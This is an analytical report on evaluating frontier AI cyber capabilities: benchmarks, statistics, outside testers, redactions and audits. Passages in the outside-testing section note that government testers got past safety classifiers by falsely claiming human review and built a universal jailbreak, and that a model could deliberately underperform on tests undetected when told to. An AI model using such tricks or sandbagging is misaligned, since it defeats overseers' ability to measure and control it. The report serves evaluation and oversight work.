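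### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI applied a modified version of its method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks to test whether Mythos Preview was the leap Anthropic had claimed.

| Type of task | Tests in the index | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on known flaws in real software | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CVE-Bench, CyberGym and a private test by the security company XBOW | A crash in CyberGym, partial credit for each step towards control in ExploitBench, and a successful attack in the others |
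| Capture-the-flag exercises | AISI's four levels, Cybench, InterCode-CTF and OpenAI's own set | Finding the hidden text |
| Simulated networks | Tests by AISI, OpenAI and the security company Irregular | Steps completed, or scenarios finished |
| Theft from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) | SCONE-bench | Share of contracts robbed within eight attempts |
| Other skills | CTI-REALM and NL2Bash | Writing rules that detect attacks, and turning plain instructions into system commands |

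By this index, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the trend would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July 2026 and Mythos Preview's in early November.

Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably above the trend. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, but this is weaker evidence that the models were equal than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI measured both models against the same line, so an error in the line would move both estimates in the same direction. The models also differed clearly on the harder tests. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on two.

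Epoch AI had to correct for benchmarks on which nobody can score 100%. ExploitGym estimates that an attacker can turn only 60–70% of its 898 flaws into full control, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the ceiling. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks but 27% of those that are probably possible. The conclusion holds for any ceiling of at least 50%.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). If 65% is still roughly the ceiling for the revised set of tasks, the model has already solved about three quarters of the solvable tasks, and ExploitGym may saturate sooner than one would expect from its scores.

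Nearly all the tests in the index are about attacking, and most are about writing exploits. When Epoch AI compiled it, no public benchmark that was still hard enough tested whether models could find flaws in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test that requires the model to find a flaw and at least crash the program. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and the publicly available Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5%, a much smaller gap than on exploit development. The seven-month lead therefore applies to building attacks and is not evidence of an equal lead in finding flaws.

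### The two versions of Mythos Preview

Some testers compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved partway through training), not the much stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. Epoch AI's index puts the early checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5, so anyone who saw only those results could reasonably conclude that the two models were equal. AISI's later tests of the April version gave a different result.

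Anthropic ran the tests in its system card on the final version of the model unless it noted otherwise, but the outside cyber testers quoted in the card had an early version. A reader who misses the note about the early version could underestimate the model that partners received.

Saturation added to the confusion, because many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version were too easy for both, like the easy benchmark in the worked example. ExploitBench and ExploitGym did separate the models, but they came out only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues write that at launch, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do. So when Anthropic decided to restrict the model in April, outsiders had no good public measure of the ability that worried the company most.

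### Anthropic's own version of the index

Anthropic also used the ECI method in the Mythos Preview system card, but to check whether AI had begun to speed up AI research so much that two years of progress would fit into one. If its models were improving no faster than before, that could not be happening, but the company would have to investigate the cause of any acceleration.

Anthropic fitted one line to the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then compared the slopes. It tried three dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date.

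That range is wide because the later line rests on very few models. For the last of the three dates, the line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic adapted its test from one by Ho and colleagues, which falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that contained none. A steeper slope is therefore a good reason to investigate but only weak evidence that progress has sped up.

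Anthropic accepted that its models had improved faster than before, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a twofold acceleration:

1. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that AI models had given them little help.
2. The slope measures work that went into building Mythos Preview, so if AI had helped, the credit would belong to older models.
3. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By its estimate, reaching a doubling this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
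4. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the advances but did not publish it, so the public can't check this evidence. The productivity argument depends on how strongly progress responds to extra research effort, which nobody can measure precisely. The second reason is sound, but it offers no reassurance about the next model. Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

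Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both use the same formula. Anthropic fitted its version to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and only a few models and tests connect those to the public results. With so few connections, small errors can stretch or shift one part of the scale relative to the other. Comparing a Claude score from Anthropic with a GPT score from Epoch AI could show a lead that doesn't exist.

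### Bigger budgets and better tools

A model usually scores higher if the tester lets it work for longer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that a full ExploitBench run cost about $36,428 for Mythos Preview and $3,075 for GPT-5.5, or roughly $299 and $25 per attempt. OpenAI might close the gap with Mythos Preview by spending more, as The Decoder suggests, but these figures aren't enough to establish that. Mythos Preview was expensive per token, so part of the difference is price rather than extra work, and some models stop improving however long they run. Plotting each model's score against the amount spent would show whether the curves meet.

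A low token limit can also hide a jump in capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI's 4.7-month estimate applies to models limited to 2.5 million tokens and to tasks they complete 80% of the time. AISI allows 100 million tokens on some of its simulated networks. A new model that is mainly better at staying on course through very long tasks could look ordinary at the lower limit. In outside tests of Mythos Preview, scores were still rising when the model reached the token limit, so those tests established only a minimum for its capability.

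The tools around a model can matter as much as the model. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up a program that runs on AI chips. With the standard tools, Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster, an apparent doubling of skill. But with an experimental set of tools, the older Opus 4.6 made the program 427 times faster. Comparing that result with Mythos Preview's result on the standard tools would make the newer model look worse.

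Testers also change the conditions between reports. OpenAI scored ExploitBench slightly differently in its card for GPT-6 Astra than in its card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised scores a little. For ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues gave models two hours, while OpenAI later limited tokens instead of time and used a revised set of 869 tasks. Differences between scores from these documents therefore partly reflect the changes in rules.

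### Counting the best of many attempts

If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would score 25% with one attempt, 76% with five and 99% with sixteen. A developer could make capability appear to jump by giving its new model five attempts and its old one a single attempt.

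Giving both models many attempts can shrink a real gap between them. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, those figures would correspond to about 70% and 25% for a single attempt. The challenges vary in difficulty, so these conversions are rough, but they suggest that allowing four attempts made the models look closer than they were.

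Counting a model's first attempt or its best of many attempts can each be fair, depending on the threat. An attacker who can fail without being noticed will keep trying, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure of the danger. But an attacker whose first failure would alert the victim needs an exploit that works the first time. The developer has to disclose which rule it used and apply the same one to both models it compares. Epoch AI's cyber index can safely mix benchmarks that allow one attempt with others that allow sixteen, because it estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark.

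A model can also succeed many times by exploiting only a few flaws. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic describes a test in which the model gets 50 groups of crashes in an old version of Firefox and tries to turn one into an attack. Almost every successful attempt in 250 trials used the same two bugs, so the results show that the model was consistent with those bugs, not that it could exploit many different ones. When Anthropic removed both bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did best. Across the two versions of the test, it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

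### Contamination and the recalled flaw

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, part of OpenAI's case for rating the model Critical, shows how contamination can work. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra the description of an old flaw, CVE-2023-6702, and its fix. Astra failed to build a working attack from these. It then recalled another old flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to take control of the program, which earned full marks under ExploitBench's rules.

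Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built an unusually reliable attack on the same flaw, CVE-2023-6702, using an approach that one of the benchmark's creators had discussed privately and dismissed as too complicated. Mythos Preview scored lower than Astra overall, but on this flaw it did what the test was designed to measure, and Astra, at least in that run, did not.

ExploitGym has a stricter rule that counts an attack only if a separate AI judge finds that it used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview took control in 226 tasks and used the intended flaw in 157 of them, while Opus 4.6 took control in 36 and used the intended flaw in 15. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded about six times as often as Opus 4.6 by the looser count and about ten times as often by the stricter one.

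Contamination inflates a score, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench uses only flaws newer than Astra's training data, and Astra still took control far more often than Sol, so its advantage did not come from memory alone. The 100% is therefore an unreliable measure of how good Astra is, but the improvement over Sol is real. However, OpenAI both wrote and ran the new test.

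Tests that use only recent flaws tend to be small, because few suitable flaws appear within a few months. Anthropic updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from smart contracts that happened after all the tested models' training data ended. Mythos Preview could have stolen $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only model to exploit every contract, including one that no other model could exploit. With so few contracts, one that holds a large sum can determine the result.

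### A standard for a material improvement

Developers and lawmakers use words like "materially" and "significantly" without defining them. A workable definition would require four things of anyone who claims that a new model is materially better at a named task:

1. It beats the old model on several tests that neither model has saturated.
2. Both models had the same budget, tools and number of attempts, or the new one did better with less.
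3. At least some of the tasks are newer than both models' training data, or were never public.
4. The developer describes the effect on real work, such as a job that used to take an expert a week and now takes a day.

A claim that capability has jumped needs to name the task tested, because skill at one kind of attack may not carry over to another. David Brumley, who helped create ExploitBench, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* that results on Chrome might not be repeated on an ordinary web application.

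Astra's improvement over Sol at exploit development comfortably meets the first three conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems and Sol solved 34, so neither was near the maximum. In OpenAI's test of software that confines programs and filters traffic, Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one. That test relied almost entirely on unpublished flaws. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Sol failed every attempt at another new test, a simulated network that AISI spent five months building, while Astra succeeded at least once. On SRE-Bench, Astra did better than Sol while writing about a quarter as much text, so a bigger budget can't explain the gain.

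Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 meets the first condition, but only since May, when the harder benchmarks appeared. It largely meets the second, because both models worked under the same limits on turns or time, though not on cost. The fresh evidence for it is thinner, mainly the 12 smart contracts and the new flaws that Anthropic's researchers found.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for both models. Anthropic described engineers with no security training who had a working exploit by morning, and OpenAI described a complete attack on a browser after 41 hours. Both are effects on real work, but neither company published how its older model did on the same target in the same amount of time. For vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI could not separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of the extra money spent on searching. A fair trial would be simple to design. A software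 company could give the old and new models equal budgets and the same unexamined code, then have reviewers who don't know which model wrote each report count the serious flaws they confirm.

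## Testing by outsiders who are given access

Few outsiders can run a trial like that, because the developer must first give them access to the model. AISI, the UK government's testing institute, had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its launch and published some of the first independent results on it.

### The UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, the first of which is a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview scored 73% on the expert-level exercises, for which AISI gave each model five runs of up to 50 million tokens per task. In AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, so a gap of a few points between two models on these tasks is weak evidence that one is more capable.

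The second kind uses simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The 32-step company network is named The Last Ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

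The range has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given a way in. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

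AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which according to The Decoder was the one that Anthropic's partners had. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model finishes 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

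Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts with the full budget, while Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten. If the two models were equally good at the task, three successes in 20 attempts would all go to the same model about 21% of the time by chance. The table applies the same calculation, Fisher's exact test, to other pairs.

| Comparison on The Last Ones | Attempts finished | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good |
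|---|---|---|
| First Mythos Preview version and Opus 4.6 | 3 of 10, 0 of 10 | 21% |
| First Mythos Preview version and two older models (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) combined | 3 of 10, 0 of 20 | 3% |
| Newer and first Mythos Preview versions | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 37% |
| Newer Mythos Preview version and GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 37% |

The average number of steps uses more of the data because it includes how far the failed attempts got, but it is not separate evidence from the number of complete runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview took in total. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average, so about four fifths of the six-step gap between the two models' averages comes from the three complete runs.

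The Last Ones gives fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the older models, but it can't show that the newer checkpoint beat the first one or GPT-5.5. Cooling Tower adds a little evidence, since no other model had finished it. Tests with more tasks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, provide stronger evidence.

More attempts would help, but they are expensive. To have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one, a tester would need about 40 attempts with each model. At Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million input tokens, an attempt that used the full token budget would cost an ordinary customer at least $2,500 before discounts, or $100,000 for 40 attempts.

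### What a tester needs

A tester needs the version that customers will get. Anyone who read only AISI's first report would have thought that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but the version that partners had could. AISI warned that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model.

The tester also needs a version of the model without refusals or filters. Otherwise, a low score may reflect those safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it until it got past the safeguards. Testing only the protected version would have made it hard to separate how dangerous the model is from how well the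 filters work.

Tests that allow too little time or computing power underestimate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's token limit. Investigations also need enough time. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A report based on only the first two days would have relied on incomplete records.

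A model's score means little unless other models were tested in the same way. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the safety scores in its GPT-6 Astra system card with those in earlier cards, because the tests and scoring rules change. It also corrected Astra's results on a health test 19 days after the release because it had misconfigured the test. An outsider who repeats a developer's test on both the old and new models can compare their scores directly and may catch such mistakes.

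The tasks must also be hard enough. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute is now building ranges with active defences.

Another, newer problem is that the model may deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when told to. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does it unprompted, but an outsider who sees only the model's answers would have trouble ruling that out. It could help to give testers access to the model's internal activity, or to let them train it further on the test tasks and see whether its score suddenly rises.

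### The US center, Irregular and the outside tests of Astra

CAISI, the US government's testing center, has had some of the deepest access to Anthropic's safeguards. By 2025 Anthropic was giving CAISI and AISI its design documents, a list of known weaknesses, and the live scores its classifiers assigned to each attempted attack. At critical times the teams were in touch daily. The testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the classifiers. They also built a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

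This probably made Anthropic's models safer, but the public learnt about it from Anthropic. The public also knows of CAISI's June 2026 tests of Fable 5 only second-hand, because officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, has a benchmark called CyScenarioBench that allows comparisons between competing developers. A run counts only if the model completes a whole attack. Epoch AI collected scores from the developers' own reports and confirmed with Irregular that the scores were comparable.

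| Model | Developer | CyScenarioBench runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |

These figures support Anthropic's claim that the Mythos models were better than its public ones at carrying out complete attacks. They are less informative about the lowest-scoring models, because a model that always fails at the last step scores zero, just like one that never gets started. The developers publish the scores, so each can decide whether and when the public sees a result that makes its model look dangerous or weak.

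Irregular's and AISI's tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the best evidence that Astra reached the Critical threshold is still the browser and operating-system trials, which OpenAI supervised itself. Another outside company, Gray Swan, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and documents could take control of Astra. That test matters for customers' safety, but it doesn't measure how well Astra can hack.

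### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had unusually deep access to Anthropic in autumn 2026. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In April, Anthropic had concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of that research.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, including three that had finished training since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

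METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic trains less towards benchmarks than its competitors do. METR settled on an estimate of roughly 2, said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

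METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was entitled to remove any non-public information, but METR was entitled to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

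Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, and so make the danger worse. The second reason is plausible, but it covers the same information that Anthropic would want to hide from competitors anyway, so a reader can't tell which reason led to a given redaction.

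The redactions matter more because METR thought much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't examine it to form their own. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors.

Even so, METR told the public something it couldn't have learnt otherwise. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR also read the private version, which put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It concluded that the public report understated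 the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions. An evaluator that repeatedly contradicts a developer in public is more believable when it agrees with that developer on something the public can't check.

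Outside reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI will act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the lighter redaction, since a competitor has more to gain from learning how to speed up research than from reading about another company's risks.

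### Who pays

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It accepts free tokens from them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Losing those tokens would be inconvenient, but METR could keep operating without them, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

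Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the source of such donations. He argues that many evaluators belong to one network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. He also argues that the same people move between evaluators, funders and AI companies. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ran an AI programme at a philanthropic fund.

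People who share funders and assumptions may well share blind spots, and they may be too ready to see danger. That is a different problem from depending on the company they are assessing, and it isn't evidence that a particular finding is wrong. Readers who doubt a researcher's motives can usually check the data, but Anthropic's redactions prevent that here.

Accenture, a consultancy, has a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic chose it as its first embedded evaluator, so Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government and that neither source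 exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence, including financial independence, among the things evaluators need, a requirement Accenture doesn't yet meet well.

AISI and CAISI don't need the developers' money, but they need their cooperation because the testing is voluntary. Governments also have their own reasons to withhold results, as CAISI's silence shows.

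### Who chooses the questions and who can stop publication

Developers choose who evaluates them and what those evaluators may see. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | A narrow investigation, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
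| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, including METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have | Similar to the second tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Six METR employees have company computers and office space, but even they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Without access to the architecture, it is harder to check whether a model is new or a larger version of an old one.

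Anthropic hasn't always offered such generous terms. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Anthropic's position had apparently softened three days later. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports but does redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

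A developer can influence a report without vetoing anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that their judgement about what to write and redact had been affected by the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. An evaluator that offends one developer may lose access to that company and make other developers wary.

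### Proposals for formal audits

In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, proposed minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions include broad access, control over findings, protection from retaliation, and evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". In October, METR proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff in private, publish promptly, and disclose any limits on their access. Private interviews matter because staff may not speak frankly in front of a colleague, and one precaution under discussion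 to protect trade secrets is to have company employees watch embedded evaluators at work.

These conditions would make outside testing more trustworthy, but it would still fall short of a formal audit. In an audit, the developer makes a specific claim, such as that a model is below a threshold. The auditor tests the claim against a published standard, using records and models that the developer must provide, and issues an opinion that the developer cannot suppress. Somebody other than the developer should appoint the auditor, or at least pay it. Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation borrows from the inspectors stationed at US nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for a government regulator with legal powers, while AI evaluators are there because the company let them in.

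Stanciuc points out that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. OpenAI's own rules can't substitute for such standards, because its thresholds are vague and it published no pass mark for Astra's safeguards.

An audit can also become outdated within weeks, because it covers only the checkpoint and safeguards that the auditor saw, and the developer can change both. And if an auditor fails to make a model do something dangerous, a more skilled attacker or one with a larger budget might still succeed.

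### Proving a test result without handing over the model

Some technical methods could let outsiders confirm a result without seeing the developer's secrets. The simplest is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the file of weights. Changing even one weight produces a different string. The developer gives the fingerprint to the tester, who publishes it with the results. If an auditor later computes the fingerprint of the model on sale and it matches, the tester and the auditor have examined the same weights. This could have prevented the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview.

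A fingerprint doesn't prove that the tester ran the test honestly, or that the model got the reported score. For that, the two sides could use secure hardware, a processor with a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test. The processor loads it and signs a statement identifying the program, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
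2. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
3. The program runs the model on the questions inside the sealed area and marks the answers.
4. The processor signs a result containing the score and the fingerprints of the weights and the questions.

When a test runs inside a secure processor, the tester doesn't get the model's weights, and the developer can't train its next model on the questions because it never sees them. But both have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into earlier secure processors. Cyber ranges, the simulated networks used to test hacking ability, are also harder to protect this way than a list of questions, because the target computers and the attacker's tools must be inside the secure environment too.

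A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders verify a model's output mathematically, without having to trust a chip. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that weights with a certain fingerprint gave a certain output for a certain input. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method suits a short set of questions better than a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network.

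Either method can prove that a result is real, but not that it is representative. Suppose a model finishes 30% of its attempts at a range on average, and its developer wants it to look safe. In a set of ten attempts, the model has about a 15% chance of finishing no more than one. If the developer runs five sets and discloses only the worst, the chance that it can show such a result rises to 55%, and every signature is still valid. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on the number of attempts, or have the hardware keep a record of every run.

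If the same hardware also attached a signed fingerprint of the model to each answer, a customer could confirm that the model was the one the institute had tested, and Anthropic could prove that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights. None of this would show that the test was hard enough, that the tester drew out the model's full ability, or that the developer had no stronger model in internal use.

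## Checking claims from public evidence

Most readers will never get the access that METR or the UK institute had, but they can test some claims using the company's announcement, the figures it chooses to publish, and public records such as lists of fixed flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and it has since released most of the numbers a reader needs to check that claim.

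### Whether there were thousands of flaws

Carlini and colleagues based their claim of thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws on the 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by then. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly for 89% of these reports and were within one level for 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if the remaining findings held up equally well, they would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

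A sample of 198 reviews is reasonably large, although Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim relied on so few. If the contractors had received reports at random, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement would run from about 84% to 93%. The interval would be about as narrow if the 198 were drawn from 50,000 reports as from 5,000.

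The better objection is that the sample probably wasn't random, because Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to reviewers first. The April post also left out how many reports the estimate covered, how many of the 198 the model had rated critical, and how many turned out not to be flaws at all, so nobody outside Anthropic could redo the calculation. Anthropic later supplied most of the missing numbers.

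| Date | Reports that people had reviewed | Total findings | Result of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 | "Thousands" | Same severity as the model's in 89% |
| May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 with those ratings | 90.6% real, 62.4% high or critical |
| November | 6,376 of any severity | 37,966 | 94.2% real |

In its May update, Anthropic estimated that its 6,202 findings in open-source software included nearly 3,900 serious flaws, because 62.4% of the findings reviewed so far were confirmed as serious. A reader who doubts that the reviewed sample is representative can still test the claim of "thousands". Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, so reaching 2,000 would require another 906 of the 4,450 unreviewed findings to be serious. That is about 20%, a third of the rate among reviewed findings.

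The reviewers worked for Anthropic, so a stricter check would use the ratings of the people who maintain the software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November, Anthropic had also marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger, or 22.5%, as duplicates of its other findings. Readers can apply all these deductions to the May figure.

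| Step | Serious flaws left |
|---|---|
| The model's own ratings | 6,202 |
| Remove the 9.4% that reviewers rejected | About 5,620 |
| Reduce to the maintainers' stricter ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5) | About 3,150 |
| Remove 22.5% as duplicates | About 2,440 |

The last number is rough because the shares come from different sets of findings, but it is still in the thousands. Anthropic kept searching after the launch, so it may not have had that many on 7 April.

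The claim of more than a thousand critical flaws is less well supported. Anthropic's November dashboard compares the model's ratings of 1,868 flaws with those of outside security firms. The ratings match exactly for 88% of the flaws, almost the same as in April. But of the 302 flaws that the model called critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%. The overall figure is higher because most of the flaws were in the "high" category, where the firms agreed on 1,079 of 1,128. If the April ratings were equally unreliable, the firms would have considered only about 560 of a thousand "critical" flaws critical.

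Even that comparison may overstate the model's accuracy. In the dashboard's table, 96% of the flaws that Claude rated high or critical kept one of those two ratings, compared with 69% of the real flaws reviewers had examined by May. Models and reviewers may have improved, but selection is a simpler explanation. The table covers only flaws in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones, so many flaws that the firms downgraded may never have entered the table.

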